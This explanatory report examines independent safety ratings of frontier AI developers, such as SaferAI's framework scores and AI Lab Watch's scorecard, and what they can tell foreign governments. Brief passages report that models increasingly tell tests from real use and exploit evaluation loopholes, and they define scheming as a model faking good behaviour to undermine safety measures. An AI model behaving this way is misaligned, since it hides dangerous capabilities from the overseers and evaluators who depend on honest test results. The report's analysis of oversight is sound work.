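# Independent safety ratings of AI developers and what they tell foreign governments

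## Why a foreign government might look at safety ratings

Several nongovernmental groups that neither own nor regulate AI companies publish ratings of how well those companies manage the severe risks of their own products. They rate frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Examples include OpenAI and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in China. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, lists regulators, investors, businesses that build on the models, and civil society groups as readers who might benefit from such work. It does not single out foreign governments, though they bear part of the risk and have fewer ways than any of those readers to find out how large it is.

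### The inspection problem

If a developer loses control of a model, or thieves copy it, the damage can spread to other countries. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, in some cases for under $50 a run. Ministries and hospitals worldwide use that software. A thief who stole the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and had enough computers to run them could use the model against targets in any country. The governments of those countries would have had no say in how well the company protected the weights.

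A government can send inspectors to a company on its own territory, demand documents and punish false answers, but it can do none of this abroad without the host state's consent. Reporting laws also direct information to domestic authorities. California's SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, and Chinese rules of 2023 require providers of generative AI to report unlawful content and users' misuse to the Chinese authorities. Neither requires anyone to inform a foreign government. Even domestic authorities may receive little beyond what the law requires. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed developers in spring 2026, OpenAI answered that it had no written requirement to notify any external body.

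The European Union has partly solved this problem. A company that offers general-purpose AI there can sign a Code of Practice to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must give the EU AI Office their safety policies and report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, by June 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the code, and Elon Musk's company xAI had signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta had declined, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, the three Chinese companies in the index, had taken no public stance. Most states have less bargaining power than the EU, and even the EU could use the code to get information from only some American developers and none of these Chinese ones.

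### Competence and intention

A government may worry about a foreign developer's competence, meaning its ability to keep its systems from causing severe accidents or misuse, or about what the developer, or the state behind it, intends to do with those systems. Either problem can easily exist without the other. A company with excellent security may deliberately build a cyberweapon for its own military, while one that wishes nobody harm may leave its model weights where a criminal can copy them. The remedies also differ, since a government might offer technical help or share a warning to address incompetence, but that would be an odd response to hostility.

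Safety ratings mostly measure competence. Their indicators (the individual items on which a rater collects evidence) typically cover things like whether outsiders test a model before release, or whether anyone inside the company has authority to stop a launch. A few indicators relate to intention. In 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute added one on military use, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all dropped earlier bans on military applications. But a rival state can learn very little about military plans from a grade for how a company governs its defence contracts. A high grade for competence isn't clearly good news for that rival either, because developers who control a system well can also use it effectively.

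Raters mostly see what companies choose to disclose, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that this makes it hard to tell whether a low grade reflects poor practice or only poor transparency. Though it perhaps matters little to an investor, the distinction matters a good deal to a foreign government, because a developer may keep quiet at its own state's request while guarding its models closely.

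### Confidence-building measures

During the Cold War, states faced a similar problem because they could not see into each other's armies. One response was confidence-building measures, which are steps that states take to reduce mutual fear and misreading without accepting binding limits on what they may build. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, thirty-five states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, agreed to announce military exercises in Europe of 13,000 troops or more at least 42 days ahead. They also agreed to invite foreign observers to exercises of 17,000 troops or more, and to accept a small number of inspections on their territory each year. A general who saw troops moving on the other side of the border could then check the announced calendar, and was less likely to mistake an exercise for an invasion.

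Frontier AI fits this approach badly. The governments at Stockholm commanded the troops whose movements they announced, but private companies own most frontier models, and a ministry cannot announce what a company has not told it. Models are also harder to observe than tanks, because a model is a file and a satellite cannot detect a second copy on another continent. A model's purpose is even harder to determine. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. If such a system can find a flaw in a browser, it can help an engineer repair the flaw or an intruder exploit it.

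Even a visitor with full access might be misled. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. Ratings do not solve this problem, but they need no treaty or invitation, because raters can work from what companies publish, answers companies volunteer, and models anyone can use.

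### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Much of that published material consists of safety frameworks, which are developers' policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. In most frameworks, the developer names a capability that would make severe harm much more likely, promises to test for it, and states which protections must be in place before it continues work on, or releases, a model with that capability.

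In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, but OpenAI itself judges how much reduction is sufficient. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that threshold, the company requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

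Other companies promise less in their frameworks. All twelve describe some deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the documents and conditions for halting development in eight. Seven contain a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without this commitment, a developer can miss a dangerous capability by not trying very hard to find it.

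Frameworks have begun to carry legal force. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each time a company violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

The wider spread of frameworks began with the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from sixteen companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced the signatories, including Zhipu AI of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. In it, the company would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how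 it chose them, and describe what it would do if a model came close to them. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no protection could keep its risks below the thresholds.

The pledge also covers openness. Its full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets companies withhold from the public whatever would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share such detail with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. A company may treat a foreign government as a trusted actor but doesn't have to, so a foreign government may see only the public version.

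Four more companies joined in February 2025, bringing the total to twenty signatories. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, named the new companies as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, the last two of which are Chinese. The table sorts the signatories by home country, using the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of around December 2025.

| Home country | Framework published | No framework for severe risks, or only a partial document |
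|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (DeepMind), Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Inflection AI; IBM (summary of existing governance practices) |
| China | none | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung (framework for AI on its devices) |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | none |
| France | none | Mistral AI |

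The Future of Life Institute later checked two of the companies in the right-hand column, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Its evidence runs to 3 June 2026, some sixteen months after the deadline, and it found that neither had yet published a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had never signed, though Singer (2025) reported in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that DeepSeek was one of seventeen companies to join a similar Chinese pledge in December 2024.

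Companies can also change their policies after publishing them. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own as they approached a danger line. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text lets signatories revise their approach if they explain the change publicly, so these revisions may not all break the pledge, but they leave outsiders with less to hold the companies to.

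### The raters and four questions to ask of them

SaferAI scores developers' written policies against criteria its staff adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scores developers on the public record of what they have done and promised. The Future of Life Institute collects public documents and survey answers for a panel of experts, seven in the 2026 edition, who assign the grades. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, relies on tests of the models. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes its platform, which monitors models from 15 developers for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

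A safety rating may not reflect what a company actually does. Policies show what a company has promised, and Stelling and colleagues warn that documented commitments may not match internal practice. Even a panel with more documents sees only what companies chose to release. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it cannot assess how much a developer spends on protecting its model weights, which is one of the first things a foreign government worried about theft would want to know. Tests give more direct evidence about the product, although models can behave differently when tested, but they do not show who has physical access to the servers.

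A government also has to ask whether the rater is independent. The rater might receive money or staff from a developer, or face pressure from its own state. Its opinions can also affect its ratings. The Future of Life Institute's indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A sceptical official might say that the second indicator measures agreement with a cause. Raters also borrow from one another. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, so if both give a company poor marks, those marks may rest partly on the same reading of the same document.

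A rating's usefulness also depends on whether it covers developers in both countries. A rating based on published frameworks cannot score a company that has published none, and at the end of 2025 no Chinese signatory had published one. An official in Beijing could use such a rating to compare American companies, but an official in Washington could learn nothing from it about Chinese companies except that their frameworks were missing. A rater that includes developers from both countries has to decide how to treat a company that answers mainly to binding national rules and publishes little about itself.

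A safety rating can be out of date. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's framework between February and May 2026 and a fifth after that, so a score from 2025 doesn't describe any of them. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that SaferAI had updated its ratings that month, while AI Lab Watch had last updated its ratings in September 2025. The Institute's own index was slightly out of date when it appeared, because its evidence on DeepSeek's openness was about the V3.2 model and the company had already released V4.

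## SaferAI's scores for written safety policies

In October 2023, days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published a list of 42 best practices for frontier AI safety. Six leading companies released their own safety policies the same day, at the government's request. Fifteen researchers compared the policies with the list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, 2023), published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge. A company earned two points for each practice it met, one for each it perhaps met, and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people scored or checked each item. Anthropic received 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75% each, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta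 48%.

These percentages depended partly on how well each company had answered the government. Anthropic lost most of its points on data controls, apparently because it took questions about training data to be about user data. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft lost most of theirs because they had not yet published a policy on what they would do as their models became more capable. Microsoft had referred to the policy OpenAI was still writing. Meta did badly on securing model weights and monitoring misuse, but it favours releasing its models openly, which is hard to reconcile with keeping their weights secret. All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, so the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it too broadly.

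### From all public documents to frameworks alone

SaferAI, which is based in France, published its first ratings in October 2024. It based its standard on risk management in older industries and graded six companies on a scale of 0 to 5. According to TIME's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (2024), Anthropic came first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral were rated "very weak", and xAI scored 0. SaferAI's post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* counted only grades above 4 as strong, and no company came close. Siméon Campos, who runs SaferAI, told TIME that the ratings would fill a gap as long as governments did not do such assessments themselves.

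In that first round, SaferAI considered everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards (developers' reports on how they tested a new model). It now considers only safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic wrote in 2022 about open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of flaws to look for. If Anthropic's framework doesn't mention the practice, an outsider can't tell whether the company still does it. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, and SaferAI did not want to reward volume.

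The narrower evidence has drawbacks. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), Google DeepMind objected that SaferAI's second round of ratings, released in July 2025, left out some of its safety work. The objection is correct, but SaferAI left that work out on purpose. Mistral also dropped out of the ratings because it had no framework to score, whereas Cohere published a thin one and scored very low.

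The change also makes the two rounds hard to compare. Semafor reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024. Meta may have improved its policy, but Google DeepMind also lost credit for everything outside its framework, and we can't tell from the scores alone how much each change contributed.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI's current criteria come from a scheme that Campos and others proposed in 2025. It combines practices from older high-risk industries with newer ones from AI companies. Under the scheme, a company would identify the risks its models pose, decide how much of each risk it will accept, choose protections that keep each risk below its limit, and give particular people the authority to enforce the rules. SaferAI calls these four steps risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and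 risk governance.

In risk analysis and evaluation, a risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the level of risk, such as a model's result on a test of dangerous skills. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well a protection works. SaferAI wants companies to pair the two indicators, so that if a model crosses a threshold on the risk indicator, the company has to meet a threshold on the control indicator.

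Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that its models help somebody kill a thousand people. Its key risk indicator is a test of how much a model can help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. Once a model passes a certain score, the company has to show that its key control indicator, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), is below 1%. It also has to explain why a rate that low keeps the yearly risk within the company's limit. If it can't get the rate below 1%, it stops work on the model until it can. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed has published anything this complete.

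SaferAI divides the four dimensions into 65 criteria and writes a checklist for each. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention it, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment with few details, and 50% for a structured approach with important gaps. It gets 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for a comprehensive treatment, and 100% for the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller near the two ends because SaferAI thinks that distinguishing no mention from a bare acknowledgement takes more precision than distinguishing two mid-range answers.

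SaferAI also gives a lower score to a company that writes "we may consider" pausing than to one that writes "we will" pause. It reasons that a framework should let outsiders know in advance what the company will do, and they can't know this if the company has kept its options open.

SaferAI then averages the scores, weighting each criterion by how important it thinks the practice is. In some cases it takes the higher of two scores instead, because a company can reach the same goal in either of two ways, such as by evaluating its models rigorously itself or by getting outsiders to do so. The four dimensions count equally in the overall score. Anthropic scored 26% on risk identification, 21% on risk analysis and evaluation, 41% on risk treatment and 49% on risk governance, for an overall score of 34%.

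One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the dimensions, and another gave those for governance. Two more then checked that the scores were consistent across companies. SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores, and publishes quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each. An official who doubts a score can look up the passage it is based on and decide whether SaferAI read it fairly.

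### What the twelve companies scored

The table gives the scores from the March 2026 version of SaferAI's paper, which predate SaferAI's July 2026 update. They differ little from the July 2025 scores, when Anthropic had 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
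| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
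| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, while researchers in 2023 gave it 82%. The 2023 researchers compared companies with a government list, some of which was easy to satisfy, but SaferAI compares them with an ideal drawn from nuclear power and aviation. The lower score therefore does not mean that Anthropic's policies got worse after 2023.

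All twelve companies scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept. Some do describe the kind of disaster they are concerned about. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For malicious use, xAI sets the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But neither company says how likely such an event would have to be before it held a model back, and without a probability it is hard to show that a company has accepted too much risk.

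Most of the companies watch for two to four kinds of risk, typically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control over the model. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover new kinds. Scores for protections against loss of control were also low, with a median of 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, mainly because it describes how a model should behave if the protections work, though it does not say how it would measure this.

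Governance scores vary more. Anthropic is the only company with a dedicated executive for these risks, its Responsible Scaling Officer. SaferAI could not tell whether this person makes the decisions or checks decisions made by others. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. All twelve scored 0% on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. This last gap should worry a foreign government, whose only information about a model's dangers may be what outside evaluators publish.

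A government worried about theft would look first at SaferAI's score for containment, which covers the security measures that keep a model from being stolen or from copying itself elsewhere. Amazon scored 74% after describing its security over nearly three pages, including the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and Naver and xAI 0%. In its framework, xAI states only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", though the company may well have good security that it prefers not to describe. Amazon's score shows that it has explained its security well, which is some evidence, but not proof, that the security is good.

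Several of these scores apply to frameworks that companies have since replaced. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has replaced several times, and the Future of Life Institute lists new versions from Google DeepMind and Meta in April 2026. SaferAI had given Google DeepMind 25% for its capability thresholds, partly because most of them had only one level. The new version addresses this criticism by adding a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. As of June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI and xAI had not changed their frameworks since 2025, so the older scores are a better guide to those two companies.

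SaferAI also rates only one document per company. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which SaferAI left out because it considered the older policy more comprehensive. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework's March 2026 version defines the risks it covers partly by numbers, including more than 50 deaths in a single incident or $1 billion in damage. SaferAI gave OpenAI and xAI some credit for similar figures, so Anthropic might have scored higher on risk tolerance if SaferAI had counted both documents.

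### The peer ceiling

Low scores against an ideal don't show that a company could reasonably have done better. To find out what is feasible, Stelling and colleagues calculate a peer ceiling, which is the weighted score a company would get if it matched the highest score of any rated company on each criterion, using the usual weights. The ceiling is 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%. By dimension, it is 75% for governance, 54% for risk treatment, 47% for risk identification and 28% for risk analysis and evaluation.

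This is a good answer to a company that calls SaferAI's standard unrealistic, since some other company has already written each provision that counts towards the ceiling. But it shows only that each provision is possible by itself. A small company may be unable to afford all of them, and some may suit one company's structure and not another's. The ceiling also depends on the highest score for each criterion, so it rises if SaferAI is too generous to one company on one criterion. Adding companies to the ratings can also raise the ceiling but cannot lower it.

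The 28% ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation looks like a mistake. OpenAI scored 28% in that dimension, so by that ceiling a company with every best provision could do no better than OpenAI. But OpenAI got only 10% for specifying how secure its models must be at each level of capability, while G42 got 90%. Google DeepMind also did better than OpenAI at tracking changes in the outside world that make a model more dangerous. If OpenAI copied those two provisions and kept its own strengths, its score would rise above 28%. SaferAI may have entered the leading company's score instead of the ceiling. In the body of the paper, the top score and the ceiling for this dimension also match, but at 30%.

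If this is right, the overall ceiling should also be higher than 51%. The paper's conclusion that the industry lacks robust approaches to risk analysis would then be weaker, because it is based on the low ceiling.

### Whether a good policy means a safe company

Stelling and colleagues use xAI as an example of the gap between policy and practice. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document that reports a model's tests. A draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, published in August 2025. It still scored 21% on risk analysis and evaluation, the same as Anthropic.

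SaferAI replies that its criteria cover things a company ought to make public anyway. If a company does more than it says, it can raise its score by saying so. That seems a fair demand on companies, but it doesn't help a foreign government find out what happens inside one. SaferAI concedes that, without independent audits, outsiders can't identify companies that break their promises. It hopes that fines will bring practice closer to policy.

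A promise can also be useless even if the company keeps it. A company could set its danger threshold so high that a model would do serious harm before reaching it, and still score well for having a threshold. It could get credit for hiring auditors who know nothing about AI. SaferAI admits that its method can't detect either problem, and that detecting them would require internal documents and data on whether the protections work.

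In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) had proposed a more direct way to judge quality. Governments, academics and civil society groups would grade a framework from A to F on seven broad criteria, including robustness. The paper did not apply the rubric to any company. Stelling and colleagues object that a company can't tell from a word like "robustness" what to change, and they expect a framework that does well on their 65 criteria to do well on broader ones too. This may be true of most frameworks, but the company with the useless threshold would do well on SaferAI's checklist, while a competent grader using the rubric would presumably mark it down.

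The scores also depend on the ideal SaferAI chose. AI companies have had only a few years to develop their methods, while aviation and nuclear power have had decades. SaferAI agrees that its benchmark is aspirational and that low scores may be natural at this stage. It argues that regulators and investors may still expect frameworks to give the kind of assurance that other dangerous industries provide. It adds that those industries learned largely from their accidents, and some AI accidents might be too big or too permanent to learn from. This is a good reason to hold AI companies to a high standard early, but it doesn't establish what a particular score means for safety, and the table doesn't show that Anthropic is twice as safe as Nvidia.

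### Firm promises and close calls

SaferAI's preference for firm wording is open to dispute. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and withdrew some earlier promises. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research centre GovAI concludes that on balance honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that the company won't follow in practice. On SaferAI's scale, a company generally loses points when it replaces "we will" with "we may", even if it was never going to do what it had promised. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that unless companies publish a list of changes with reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

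SaferAI doesn't always seem to apply the preference consistently. OpenAI commits in its framework to halt development at its highest capability threshold. xAI says only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and only if the risk is "material and unjustifiable". Both companies scored 50% on the criterion for pausing, though SaferAI calls xAI's wording heavily hedged. Cohere's score for justifying what it excludes is also puzzling. Cohere explained that it leaves out nuclear risks and self-replicating models because the research on them is immature, but it still got no more than 10%. SaferAI may think this a poor reason, but another reader could defend a score of 25%.

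Disagreements of this size can change the order of companies with similar scores. There are 65 criteria, so moving a company from 25% to 50% on a criterion of average weight would raise its overall score by 25/65, or about 0.4 points. Three such changes would be enough to put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, which leads it by one point, or OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. It would take about forty to bring Anthropic down to the median. The table is therefore reasonably good evidence that Anthropic's written policy meets SaferAI's criteria better than Amazon's does, but very weak evidence that it meets them better than OpenAI's.

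The overall ranking also depends on the equal weighting of the four dimensions. On risk treatment alone, the dimension that covers the protections themselves, Microsoft ranks third and G42 fifth. G42 ranks third overall, mostly because of its governance score.

### SaferAI and G42

SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and discloses this in footnotes to the paper. G42 scored higher than Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It got 90% for having a management committee on AI risk, where Meta got 25% and every other company got 0%. It also got 90% for promising annual external audits and 90% for its security thresholds, which OpenAI could learn from.

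G42 could have earned its high score without any favouritism, because it had help from people who believed in SaferAI's criteria, and a policy written with such help will probably meet them. The other companies wrote down what they thought important, and some of it happened to match the criteria. G42's high score is therefore weaker evidence that its managers understand the risks or will do what the policy promises.

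The help also affects the peer ceiling, which SaferAI uses to show what companies have managed without any change in their circumstances. Some of the provisions that raise the ceiling come from a document SaferAI worked on. The 75% ceiling for governance, the highest of the four, includes G42's risk committee and external audits.

SaferAI generally answers doubts about its judgement by saying that several researchers reviewed every score and that anyone can read the reasons. All the reviewers co-wrote the paper, however, so their review can't settle a question about SaferAI's own interest. The published reasons help more, because a sceptical official can compare G42's promise of annual audits with Anthropic's promise of roughly annual reviews, which got 75%, and judge whether the gap is justified. Anthropic's reviews cover only whether it followed its procedures, and G42 likewise describes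 its audits as checks of compliance. Both companies promise to consult outside experts on their safeguards, though G42 promises this only "as deemed appropriate". Based on these passages, the two could reasonably have received the same score.

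## AI Lab Watch and scores based on the public record

Unlike SaferAI's current ratings, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch gave companies credit for research papers and test reports as well as written policies. He launched it on 30 April 2024, and in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) he called it "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people". He listed what a developer should do to make its models safer, then looked for public evidence that each company was doing it. In May 2025 he replaced the scorecard with one written from scratch.

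### How the scorecard works

Stein-Perlman groups the actions on his list into seven categories. He weights both the actions and the categories by how important he thinks they currently are for safety and by how much they reveal about a company. A company's percentage is therefore roughly the weighted share of the actions that he could see it was taking. The table gives the scores on AI Lab Watch as of 13 July 2025.

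| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
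| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sharing risk information | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Overall | | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

No company scored above 12% on scheming, misuse or extreme security, which together make up 45% of the weight. Scheming is when a model fakes good behaviour and undermines safety measures to gain power. Extreme security means being able to protect model weights and code from even the world's most capable hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. All three categories cover preparations for more capable models, so a low score in them doesn't show that a company's current product is dangerous.

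More than three quarters of Anthropic's overall score comes from risk assessment and safety research. But the ranking depends much more on which actions Stein-Perlman put on the list and how he judged each one than on the category weights. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would have 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, and the only change in the order would be that xAI drew level with Meta.

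### Sharing information and planning

A foreign government would probably care most about whether a company shares information on incidents, risks and what its models can do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists some of the evidence public in the same month. OpenAI had published reports on people it caught misusing its models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Stein-Perlman still gave Meta 0%, so signing the agreement does not seem to have earned a company any points by itself.

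The 28% for xAI is harder to explain. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), Stein-Perlman wrote that xAI did not test its models for dangerous capabilities, so it can hardly have earned those points by sharing test results. In *What AI companies should do* (2024), he had asked companies and their leaders to talk publicly about extreme risks, describe a plausible worst case and state how likely they think it is. If he used the same criterion in the scorecard, a company could earn points for its chief executive's public statements about risk even if it did no testing.

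Under the planning category, a company should prepare for the possibility that dangerous capabilities appear soon and that safety is difficult. The 2024 list includes "if-then planning", in which a company decides in advance how it will respond to particular warning signs. OpenAI's safety framework has this form, yet OpenAI got 0%. Stein-Perlman had called the April 2025 version of that framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". In the same month that he gave OpenAI 0%, SaferAI gave its framework 33%. An official who saw only the 0% would think OpenAI had planned much less well than an official who saw only the 33%.

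### Do test results support the companies' claims?

Alongside the new scorecard, Stein-Perlman announced a companion site, AISafetyClaims.org, which covers the tests that companies use to argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. Such a test is convincing only if the company says what result would have shown danger and tries hard to draw out what the model can do. Stein-Perlman argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that companies usually don't specify such a result and often do a poor job of drawing out the model's capabilities.

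OpenAI, for example, reported that its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. It concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind ruled out dangerous capabilities in Gemini 2.5 Pro based partly on open-ended testing, but it shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

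Small changes in test method can greatly change a model's score. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by giving the model several attempts. Meta concluded from low scores that its models were far from being dangerous hackers. When other researchers let one of these models reason step by step and use tools, its score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that this model wasn't dangerous, but he objects that Meta's tests could not have shown whether it was.

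He calls these examples cherry-picked, because companies disclose too little for a systematic comparison. Broader studies support the same conclusion. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access to the model they had. Mahule, in *From Claims to Compliance*, checked 412 claims in AI model documentation and benchmark reports, and found good support for only 26.3% of the claims about safety. That sample came from a public repository and a university benchmark, so it is weak evidence about frontier developers in particular.

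Some readers objected to Stein-Perlman's argument. One asked who gets to decide what a good test is. Another defended Anthropic's high danger thresholds, arguing that current tests don't measure long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model that beats experts on a test may still give an attacker little practical help. Stein-Perlman himself wasn't sure how much the tests mattered. He didn't expect the results to change what companies do, and he wrote "I don't really see it" about the idea that they might help inform governments. A ministry would probably struggle to use a test score if the company won't say which score would be alarming.

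### What a percentage means

Stein-Perlman himself wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025) that he didn't "feel great" about his numbers and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that they help readers find the interesting parts of what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

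Another reader called it silly to give a score based on guesswork, and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Nobody in the discussion answered him. The method implies that 100% means a company does everything on the list. A score of 37% has no natural meaning, because two companies could reach it through completely different actions. The method also doesn't set a threshold for how much a company must do before its risks are acceptable, so the company in first place might still be reckless.

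Since its first version, the scorecard has been accused of penalising open release. In 2024 Stein-Perlman wanted companies to keep their most powerful models private or offer them only through an API, which lets customers use a model without having a copy. Otherwise, he wanted them to at least name a test result that would make them stop releasing weights. A critic objected that open release wasn't clearly harmful at that point. Stein-Perlman agreed that a company should be able to satisfy such criteria with a credible plan for restricting dangerous models later, but he doubted that this would change any company's score. He also conceded that parts of his site contradicted this principle by requiring companies to keep their weights private.

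The 2025 version didn't fully solve this problem. The misuse category covers models offered through an API, and the security category covers protecting weights, so a company that publishes its weights is unlikely to earn points in either. Meta got 0% in both. This may be the right result for a model that could do catastrophic harm, since nobody can recall published weights, but for a weaker model it penalizes a business strategy.

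The same critic was surprised that Microsoft scored only 1% for risk assessment, because Microsoft and other companies had promised the White House in 2023 to test their models. Microsoft's score was still 1% in 2025.

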